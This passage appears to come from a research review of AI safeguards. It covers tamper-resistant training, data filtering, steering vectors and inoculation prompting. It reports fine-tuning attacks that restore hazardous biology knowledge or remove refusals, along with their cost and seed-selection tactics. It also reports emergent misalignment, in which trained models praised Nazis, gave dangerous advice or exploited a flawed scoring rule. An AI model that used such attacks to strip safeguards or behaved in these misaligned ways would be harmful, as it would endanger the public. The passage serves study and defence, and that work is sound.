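A software problem explained TAR's sensitivity to data order. Tamirisa and colleagues had set different seeds for the simulated attacks in training and the attacks in testing. After Qi and colleagues reported their results, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a popular software library's sampler, which decides the order of examples when training runs on several chips, was replacing their seeds with a default. As a result, the tests included only data orders that had already been used in training.

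They corrected the error and repeated a 1,000-step attack with five data orders. The attacker made little progress in the first 500 steps with any of the orders, but whether the safeguard held at 1,000 steps depended on the order. Resistance over 500 steps was similarly consistent in nearly all the other attacks they tried, and the revised paper reports averages over three seeds for attacks of that length. It claims resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas the first version, according to Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to as many as 5,000.

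The rationale correctly predicted some resistance, since training against 64-step attacks protected the model from attacks about eight times as long, with data orders not used in training. But the rationale doesn't predict where the resistance should end, and only the corrected test revealed that limit. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR is less reliable against some learning rates outside those used in training, and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which uses less compute because it trains only a small number of weights.

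A bug like this is hard to notice because the code accepts a seed, the researchers record it, and the results agree across repeats. They could have caught it by checking that different seeds produced different data orders.

### Resistance for another reason

TAR's objective rewards uncertainty after an attack, but it doesn't specify how the model should stay uncertain. Qi and colleagues found that in the first few steps of failed attacks, the gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights, became extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that these huge steps damaged the model so that it could no longer learn properly. When they used settings that kept early training stable, the loss fell smoothly and the hazardous knowledge came back.

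Tamirisa and colleagues interpreted similar behaviour as success. In their tests, the attacked model stayed close to maximum uncertainty for about 200 steps, which is what the objective trains for. The two accounts are compatible, because destabilising early training is one way to keep an attacked model uncertain, and the objective does not distinguish this from putting the knowledge truly out of reach. The team had seen a version of this problem during development. With an earlier loss function, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, so they chose a different loss.

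They also mention that when TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on harmless subjects is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. The pattern fits the suspicion that failed attacks damage the whole model, but doesn't prove it.

One way to test whether information has been removed from a model is to train it on data that doesn't contain the information and see whether the information comes back. Qi and colleagues ran this test on both safeguards. Training on only 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Further training on the text that TAR was supposed to preserve restored much of the TAR model's hazardous knowledge. The outcome depends on the data and settings. When Tamirisa and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned TAR on economics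 texts, hazardous accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But a single recovery is enough to show that the knowledge was still in the weights.

RepNoise is the more difficult case for anyone who trusts verified mechanisms, because Rosati and colleagues had found a real change in the activations, and removing parts of the method had the effects they predicted. Their evidence shows that RepNoise alters the model deeply, but not that it removes harmful information, which the safeguard's durability depended on.

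### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep hazardous documents out of the training data, so that there is no hazardous knowledge to remove later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. If a model never saw those documents, an attacker has no hidden ability to uncover and must teach it the subject from the beginning.

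O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They listed terms common in documents about hazardous biology and kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, without further checks. Their stronger filter removed all the others. A weaker version, applied late in training, used a small language model to check whether their content was a concern. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

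A model can score 46% on the usual test of hazardous biology knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

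O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two full fine-tuning runs and two parameter-efficient ones. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, a test that RepNoise and TAR had failed, left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. This is good evidence that filtering works for the stated reason. But these four fine-tuning runs on hazardous text don't show how much the result would vary between pretraining runs, and O'Brien and colleagues say that a better attack might do more damage.

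Filtering keeps a model from learning a fact in training, so it should not stop the model from using that fact when it appears in the prompt. The filtered models did answer hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tested. Filtering also seems to do little about tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

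O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous documents with errors and mixed them into training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering. This contradicts another prediction, which was that false information about a subject should make a model even more resistant than ignorance does. The false documents often raised test scores, and the researchers suspect that these documents familiarised the model with the subject enough to help it guess.

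O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than the computing, since the hazardous-biology dataset and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the same attack would cost less than $100 in computing to reverse the safeguard if the attacker already had suitable data.

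Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of pretraining for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing for this, but even the largest needed only about $80 worth. Filtering therefore had the predicted effect in these models too, but anyone who had the missing data could reverse it.

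Filtering can help much less when the subject is broad. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of their pretraining text and measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the filtered model's medical predictions as good as an unfiltered model's. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the filtered model had probably learned a good deal of medicine anyway, because medicine overlaps with so much other text.

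Glarou and Jaggi then modified pretraining so that, every 50 steps, they made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. Averaged over three fine-tuning seeds, the attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with size, although they changed the suppression strength for the largest model. Rosati and colleagues had tried the same basic operation on a finished model, where it offered little resistance to strong attacks. The timing of the operation may matter more than the operation itself, though the two experiments also differed in subject and model size.

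### Seven defences under the same attacks

New defences usually come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of nine attacks and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They kept the combination that made the model most harmful, provided its general ability fell by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, the search can select broken models, which might agree to a harmful request without being much help. One model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 59% to 18%.

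They reimplemented seven defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood all the attacks. On two of the models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

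This comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR because it measures refusal of harmful requests, while TAR's main results concerned hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported only a modest benefit for refusal. The comparison also does not include filtering or RepNoise.

Poor tuning could also explain some of the failures, since Hossain and colleagues first used the default settings from the original papers. They therefore tuned two defences, TAR and Booster, against a much weaker attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The benefit depended heavily on the base model. Tuning cut Booster's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

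### Average and worst-case survival

Most methods can be judged by their average result across training runs. A developer who trains a model to give shorter answers, for example, wants the method to work with a typical seed. The average is also informative about users who weaken a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, because they don't choose among seeds. It is less informative about attackers, who can retrain the model many times and keep only the runs that remove the safeguard.

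Suppose an attack succeeds with one data order in five. The safeguard looks fairly good on average because it holds in 80% of runs, but an attacker who tries five orders has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success. A tester who tries five orders would never see the safeguard fail about a third of the time.

Averaging over different attacks can hide just as much. TAR's first evaluation reported a mean over 28 attacks, but Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used the parameter-efficient method that largely defeated the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the mean would be below 30%, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that any attack had worked. The mean depends on how many versions of each attack the testers included, whereas an attacker can use whichever one works best.

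No test can cover every way of changing a model's weights, so a worst-case claim needs limits. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with household safes, where one rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the kinds of training allowed, the attacker's data and the computing budget, and report the worst result found within those limits. The corrected TAR paper comes close with its 500-step limit, although its main figures are still averages. For data filtering, the rating would also have to include what an attacker would need to do to get the removed data, which nobody has measured for material that is actually dangerous.

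## Steering a model along directions in its activations

Unlike the safeguards in the previous section, steering needs no training. It changes a model's activations while the model is running, without changing its weights. The rationale is that a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction among the activations, so pushing them along that direction should increase the trait and pushing them the opposite way should reduce it. Each attempt takes little computing, so researchers can vary the details and test which parts of this rationale are correct.

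### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters uses 4,096 of them. We can treat this list as a point in space. The linear representation hypothesis is that many traits and concepts correspond to directions in that space. Researchers have found such directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, but nobody has shown that every trait has one.

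The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it in four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the trait. To study a preference for quick rewards, both texts might offer $10 now or $100 in a week. One ends with the letter for taking the $10 and the other with the letter for waiting.
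2. Run the model on both texts and record its activation at one layer, at the final letter.
3. Subtract the activation without the trait from the activation with it, and average these differences over all pairs. The average is the steering vector.
4. When the model answers a new question, add the vector to its activations at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.

If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations with and without the trait, s is the steering vector and λ is the strength, then

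s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻), and the steered activation is a + λs.

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two texts have in common, such as their topic, and leave only the trait.

Suppose that a model had only two numbers in each activation. The table works through two invented traits with three pairs of texts each.

| | Quick rewards | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Activations with the trait | (4, 3), (5, 2), (3, 1) | (5, 2), (1, 5), (0, −1) |
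| Activations without it | (1, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2) | (1, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2) |
| Differences | (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1) | (4, 0), (−1, 3), (0, −3) |
| Steering vector | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Directional agreement | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Separation | 3 | 0.5 |

If a new question gives the activation (1.5, 4), steering towards quick rewards at strength 1 moves it to (4.5, 4). Strength 0.5 moves it to (3, 4), and strength −1 moves it to (−1.5, 4), away from the trait.

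The flattery vector is less useful. Its three differences point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the vector is only a third as long. For the second pair, it points slightly away from the text that shows the trait, so using it to steer the model on a similar question would tend to have the wrong effect.

The last two rows measure this problem. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference. A cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Separation, written d′, compares the gap between the two groups along the steering vector with the spread inside each group:

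d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / √(½(variance with trait + variance without)).

For quick rewards this is 3/1, and for flattery it is 1/2.

### A third of answers move the wrong way

Braun tested the method on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about how an assistant behaves, including its preference for quick rewards and willingness to manipulate people. Braun made each vector from 250 pairs of texts at layer 13 of the Llama 2 chat model and tested it on 500 other questions, measuring the model's score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer.

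Steering had the intended effect on average, but about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction. That share was 3% for the most reliable set of questions and 50% for the least reliable set, where the vector was as likely to reduce the trait as to increase it.

Braun then varied how the training texts brought out the trait. The texts could begin with an instruction to show or avoid the trait, begin with five worked examples, end with the answer already filled in, or combine these. The two texts would be identical without at least one of these, so there were seven possible combinations. For the same trait, vectors from different combinations had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so the least similar vectors were hardly more alike than random ones.

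Despite this, no combination was clearly better than the others. With each, 29 to 43% of answers moved the wrong way, and traits that were easy to steer with one combination were usually easy to steer with the others. Results for individual questions were less consistent. For some pairs of combinations, the questions that responded best to one combination's vector tended to respond worst to the other's.

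The directions probably differ because a steering vector also picks up features of the training texts. For example, the model predicts what follows the answer if the text already includes it, and the answer itself if not. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that a typical steering vector mixes several concepts. They cite a case in which steering a model towards happiness also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

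Drawing different examples of the same kind made much less difference. With 200 or more pairs, the vectors Braun computed from repeated samples had cosines above 0.99, partly because large samples from one set share many examples. A researcher who tested only this kind of variation would conclude that the direction is very stable, even though a change of prompt format, which the rationale does not mention, could produce an almost unrelated direction.

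### Predicting where steering will fail

Across the traits Braun tested, higher directional agreement and greater separation both predicted larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a set have similar lengths, these ratios imply a directional agreement of about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

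The claim that traits are directions is a reason to try steering on any trait, but developers can't use it to predict when steering will fail. Braun's more specific account is that steering works to the extent that the examples share one direction. Developers can check this before steering, using the activations they already used to build the vector, much as they can use Razin and colleagues' score to identify risky preference pairs before DPO. An account that predicts when a method will fail is more useful than one that only motivates the method, because developers can learn from it when not to rely on the method and because a wrong prediction would count against the account.

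The prediction also held in different models, tested by a different research group. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six newer models from three families on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. The correlation between directional agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A related measure, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups, correlated slightly more strongly with steerability, at 0.69 to 0.82. Both correlations remained strong after controlling for differences between datasets or between layers.

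There are two explanations for why these measures work, and they call for different fixes. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations around a known true direction. Their measure closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). If steering fails in real models because the vector recovers the direction poorly, better examples should help. Braun suspects instead that some traits have no single straight direction to recover, so they need a more flexible intervention. The artificial data can't show which explanation is right because they were built with a true direction.

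Braun's experiments give some support to the second explanation. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training texts raised directional agreement but did not make steering more reliable. A developer who rewrites the training texts until agreement looks good may therefore not make steering any more reliable.

Part of the link with effect size probably arises because Braun added each steering vector at its own length. Vectors are shorter when differences cancel, so traits with low agreement were also steered more weakly. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid this by scaling every vector to a set multiple of the typical activation's length. The increase in answers that move the wrong way is better evidence for Braun's account, because weaker steering doesn't explain it as easily. Both studies are correlational, though, and both use multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence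 about steering in long answers.

### Unstable circuits, stable vectors

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed rationale. They argue that a trait develops over several layers, so steering should push the activations at each of those layers in compatible directions. To find these directions, they use sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. They link features in different layers if both are active on the same text and point in similar directions. The 30 links most specific to the trait form the circuit. The steering vector for each layer is the average direction of the circuit's features there.

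To test stability, they drew the contrasting examples again with two seeds and rebuilt everything for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They steered it away from toxic text and from sycophancy, here meaning agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

| | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuit edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
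| Reduction in the trait (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

The overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With 30 edges in each, the two circuits shared 26 edges for toxic text and 22 for sycophancy. Averaging can make the vectors more stable than the edges, because different features can point in similar directions. The vector is therefore fairly repeatable, but a circuit published as an explanation of sycophancy would have lost about a quarter of its edges after a new draw.

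Two seeds are very few, and they changed only the examples, not the model. The draws also came from the same pools, so they may have shared many examples. When Saadatinia and colleagues compared new draws with their original split of the data, the edge overlap was only 0.43 for toxic text and 0.22 for sycophancy, with cosines of 0.83 and 0.77. Each trait still fell by about the same amount, so the evidence is better for stable behaviour than for a stable vector.

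The effect on behaviour also depended on the choice of contrasting examples. In another test, the researchers changed only the examples that did not show the trait. For toxic text, replacing them with unrelated web pages left hardly any of the same edges but kept most of the effect. For sycophancy, unrelated text removed the effect entirely. The researchers attribute this to the sycophancy examples being multiple-choice questions, unlike ordinary text. But a new set of contrasting examples from the same domain also cut the reduction in sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014, which a difference in format probably can't explain.

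Tests of the rationale also gave mixed results. When Saadatinia and colleagues dropped the requirement that linked features point in similar directions, steering Gemma away from sycophancy no longer produced acceptably fluent text, as the rationale predicts. For toxic text, dropping the requirement slightly increased the benefit, from 0.075 to 0.088. Replacing the learned features with random ones still gave a benefit of 0.062, so much of the effect may have another cause. On a Llama model, steering at a single layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did.

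### The refusal direction in separate pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study can show whether a direction survives retraining, which drawing new examples for an unchanged model can't. It covers 12 models, made from three separate pretraining runs on the same data with four post-training seeds each. In each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

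If this direction controls refusal, intervening on it should change how often the model refuses. Chang and colleagues tested this at one layer and position fixed for all the models. The effect reached the minimum size they had set in 10 of 12 models. The other two, which came from the same pretraining run, narrowly missed it. When each model used its own layer and position, the effect appeared in all 12, while random directions had almost no effect. A refusal direction can therefore be found repeatably in these models, but the best layer and position for finding it vary.

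The direction is hard to compare between runs. It had an average cosine of 0.947 between models from the same pretraining run, but −0.02 between models from different runs, about what we would expect from unrelated directions. Models from different runs could still represent refusal in the same way, because training doesn't fix which of the numbers carries which information. In the two-number example, another run might swap the numbers, so that quick rewards lie along (0, 3) instead of (3, 0). The cosine between the two vectors would be 0, but a quarter turn would line them up exactly.

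Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation between two models' activations on the same instructions. A direction from another run had practically no effect until it was rotated. It then met their criterion in 11 of 12 models and had, on average, 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. A rotation fitted to mismatched texts gave only 4%, so rotating a direction is not enough by itself.

The match is still imperfect. Another way of fitting the rotation also succeeded in 11 models, but the model in which it failed was a different one. A closer match to a model's own directions also did not mean a larger effect. Some rotated directions with a cosine of about 0.5 worked about as well as the model's own, while others with a cosine above 0.9 had only 59 to 79% of that effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that a refusal direction can be carried from one run to another, but not that it becomes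 the other model's own direction.

Copying a steering vector without rotating it may also disrupt the model that receives it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied three steering vectors from one small Pythia model to models trained with other seeds. The vectors changed those models' predictions about 2 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. The measure counts any change, wanted or not, so the result suggests disruption more than successful steering. Chang and colleagues did not see this in their models, which were larger and underwent a different intervention.

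They also tested whether the refusal direction explains why separate runs fail on different jailbreaks. For each prompt, they shifted one model's activation along its own refusal direction until its relative position matched that of the activation in a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the similarity of separate runs and the similarity of twins. The same kind of shift at the layer and position of the 10-in-12 result closed only about 3%. The direction therefore seems to account for about half of the difference between runs, but a layer and position that work well enough for one test can be nearly useless for another.

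### Direction, layer and strength

Steering vectors reflect more than noise from the choice of examples. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts in three models, using separate halves of the stories written for each concept. Every concept's vector differed from its nearest neighbour's by more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. But repeatability alone does not show that the model uses a vector, because subtracting one average from another always gives some direction. Interventions provide stronger evidence, such as Chang and colleagues' result in all 12 models.

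The exact direction is much less certain, even within one model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors instead of computing them by averaging, and new seeds gave quite different directions for the same task. The choice of examples can matter just as much. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to steer how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, using vectors built from four kinds of cue. Three vectors pointed in similar directions in a model with 12 billion parameters, but in smaller models the vectors did not consistently agree. In one smaller model, two were almost opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.84.

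According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers the model toward or away from it. For example, a developer who has found a direction that detects dishonesty still has to test whether steering along it makes the model less dishonest.

Steering strength is easier to transfer between examples than direction. Braun found that the differences within a set had fairly similar lengths, so one strength should suit most questions if the direction is right. The range of usable strengths varies between methods. Saadatinia and colleagues compared CircuitSteer with ordinary averaged vectors at the same four layers of Gemma. When they steered away from toxic text, CircuitSteer kept the text acceptably fluent at all seven strengths they tried, while the ordinary vectors did so at only two. The ordinary vectors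 had the larger effect at their best strength, 0.232 against 0.113, so comparing only the best results would have favoured them, even though their strength is harder to set correctly.

Other settings are less well tested. When Saadatinia and colleagues varied how similar linked features had to be, the reduction in toxic text on Gemma ranged from 0.051 to 0.095. They call the result stable because this range is small compared with the standard deviation between prompts, about 0.20. But the average over 50 prompts has a standard error of only about 0.03, so the difference of 0.044 could be real or due to chance.

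When developers move to a new base model, the procedure for finding a steering vector is the safest thing to reuse. The old vector will probably be useless without a fitted rotation, and the old layer and strength are only starting points. Developers can use directional agreement as an early warning that a trait is unlikely to steer well in the new model.

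## Inoculation prompting: requesting a bad trait in training so that it is not learned

Inoculation prompting changes only the text of the training prompts, whereas steering changes a model's activations after training. Developers take data that shows a trait they don't want, add an instruction asking for that trait, and train as usual. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. The method consists of a few words of text, so its main implementation detail is the wording.

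### Emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein showed that the size of emergent misalignment varies with the seed. Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrow bad habit to unrelated situations. The team that discovered it fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

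The training data don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect by training a later model, GPT-4.1, to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suspect the model treats such answers as signs of bad intent, so training moves it away from its usual helpful character.

A single training example can show both a good trait and a bad one, so deleting the bad examples to avoid the problem could also remove good traits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) mentions code that is well documented but insecure.

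### One training example

Tan and colleagues illustrated the method with school arithmetic problems. In one, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out the total. The training answer correctly gives 72, but it is written in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants the model to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish.

Without inoculation, the model trains on the question and answer alone and learns both habits. To inoculate the model, the developer adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's message, and changes nothing else. The developer then tests the model by removing the instruction and asking an English question on a different topic. If the method works, the model answers in English and in capitals, a combination absent from its training data.

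The rationale is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model. If we treat the language as a single choice and the model already gives Spanish probability p, the loss is −ln p and the pressure to raise the model's score for Spanish is 1 − p. To use invented numbers, if p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the pressure drops from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters are as surprising as before, so the model still has to learn them.

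Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training to prevent emergent misalignment. If the instruction already makes bad answers likely, training on them puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

### The October 2025 experiments

After training with the Spanish instruction, GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish, though it also used capitals less than it did without inoculation. After training with an instruction about capitals, it never used them but still answered in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model answered in French.

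The wording of the test prompt also affected the results. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, inoculated against Spanish, answered in capitalized English 35% of the time when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Adding "Be concise." raised this to 75%.

To test emergent misalignment, they trained GPT-4.1 with three seeds on each of three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, and unpopular tastes. They asked each model eight open questions 100 times, and another model judged the answers. The "malicious, evil" instruction greatly reduced misalignment on all three datasets, but the models kept their narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

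Two more experiments tested the rationale. In one, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar instruction that did not mention them failed to. The instruction therefore has to describe the behaviour, as the rationale requires.

In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues varied what the model associated with an instruction. They first taught the Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the only instruction, and it still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they skipped the first stage, the same instruction gave no protection, and the model answered in German when told "You are Bob". This is good evidence for the rationale, because the instruction stayed the same and only the model's associations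 with it changed. However, in a version that linked Alice to capital letters, the instruction had a weaker effect than a direct request for capitals.

### Malicious or evil?

Tan and colleagues also compared four wordings of the inoculation prompt on the insecure-code data. The two that included the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero. "You are evil" was much less effective. They called this sensitivity to single words surprising.

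The rationale, at least as stated, did not predict this difference. Both words ask for much the same trait, so most people would expect them to work about equally well. But the rationale does suggest measuring how strongly each wording brings out the trait before any training, which could have given a prediction.

Wichers and colleagues independently developed the same method in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They found that instructions tend to work better if they bring out the trait more strongly before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) applied this finding. Its usual instructions often failed to bring out the trait, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rephrasings and kept the best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." This was trial and error, but they judged each wording by how strongly it brought out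 the trait before training, which should matter according to the method's rationale. They could measure this without training a model for each wording.

The measurement is useful, but Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that it could not explain all their results. One of Tan and colleagues' own experiments is also hard to explain this way. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that had been instructed to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding an instruction to hate owls during training prevented this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. They suspect that the model had learned to give weight to the word "owl", regardless of the attitude expressed towards owls.

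The rationale changed after the results came in. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues, a member of the project explained that the original theory was that a model would not learn to disobey if its instructions permitted whatever training rewarded. The later theory is that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen its bad tendencies. Under the later theory, the instruction should exaggerate the bad behaviour rather than accurately describe what the data reward, as the original theory implied. A developer who followed the original theory could therefore have chosen a weaker wording.

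How specific the wording should be also depends on the kind of training. Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that they needed quite specific instructions for supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic found that general ones work well in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues' general instruction worked in fine-tuning, but Riché and Warncke's failed on insecure code with weaker models.

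They also warn against instructions that are too specific. If an instruction brings out exactly the answers in the training data, the model has nothing left to learn and picks up neither the bad trait nor the good one. The rationale implies this limit, since training on an answer that already has p close to 1 barely changes the model.

### Three base models, three results

The basic effect has survived some changes of model. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied the method to three base models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which were pretrained with extra documents about AI behaviour. In this workshop paper, a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three models, and instructions describing the trait worked better than placebo instructions.

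A comparison across less similar models gave a more mixed result. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples about extreme sports. The unwanted trait in the training answers was dangerous advice, and the wanted trait was including some history of the sport. Plain inoculation put "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every example.

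They measured leakage as the average danger of the model's sports advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, under six kinds of system prompt with no request for dangerous advice. Retention is the share of answers that include some history with no system prompt or a neutral one.

| Training | Leakage: Qwen | Leakage: Gemma | Leakage: OLMo | Retention: Qwen | Retention: Gemma | Retention: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
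| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| One fixed instruction | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Many rephrasings | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.564 | 71.7% | 23.2% | 45.2% |

Inoculation cut leakage by about two thirds on Qwen and three quarters on Gemma but had no effect on OLMo. It also made all three models much less likely to include the history, although nobody had asked them to omit it. A developer who tested only Qwen and measured only danger would have missed both problems and judged the method a success.

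Each figure is an average over three fine-tuning runs with different seeds, all from the same released model, so the figures don't measure the effect of chance in pretraining. Three runs are enough to show falls of about 0.6, but they could miss a small effect on OLMo. OLMo had less leakage to begin with, but there was still room to reduce it, since another version of inoculation brought it down to 0.244. The rationale suggests checking whether the original OLMo gives dangerous advice when told to. If it refuses, the instruction can't make the training answers much less surprising.

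Riché and Warncke had already proposed a reason for the lost history. A model can tie everything it learns to any fixed feature of its training prompts, and then show less of it when that feature is missing. They reran or extended seven published experiments, and in some of them even an irrelevant sentence in the training prompt, such as a fact about honey, suppressed traits. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing, regardless of the prompt's meaning. They still think most of the effect is real inoculation when the method works well.

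If a fixed sentence causes the problem, varying it should help. Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing the instruction restored wanted traits but often brought back unwanted ones too. They ran only one seed for each result, but Africa and Holmes saw the same pattern with three seeds. Rephrasing raised both retention of wanted traits and leakage of unwanted ones on all three models, but by very different amounts. It barely raised leakage on Gemma, while on Qwen it undid more than half of the protection.

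Inoculation may also be unsuitable for some traits. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested it on models that agree with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The inoculated models rarely corrected the user. Making the model less likely to agree is not enough here, because it also has to give the right answer.

### Misalignment behind contextual cues

Inoculation can leave bad behaviour in the model that returns when a prompt contains the right cue, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. Part of this follows from the rationale, because a model that learned to be malicious when told to should still be malicious when told to. But Tan and colleagues had found, to their surprise, that "You write secure code" also brought misalignment back in models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction.

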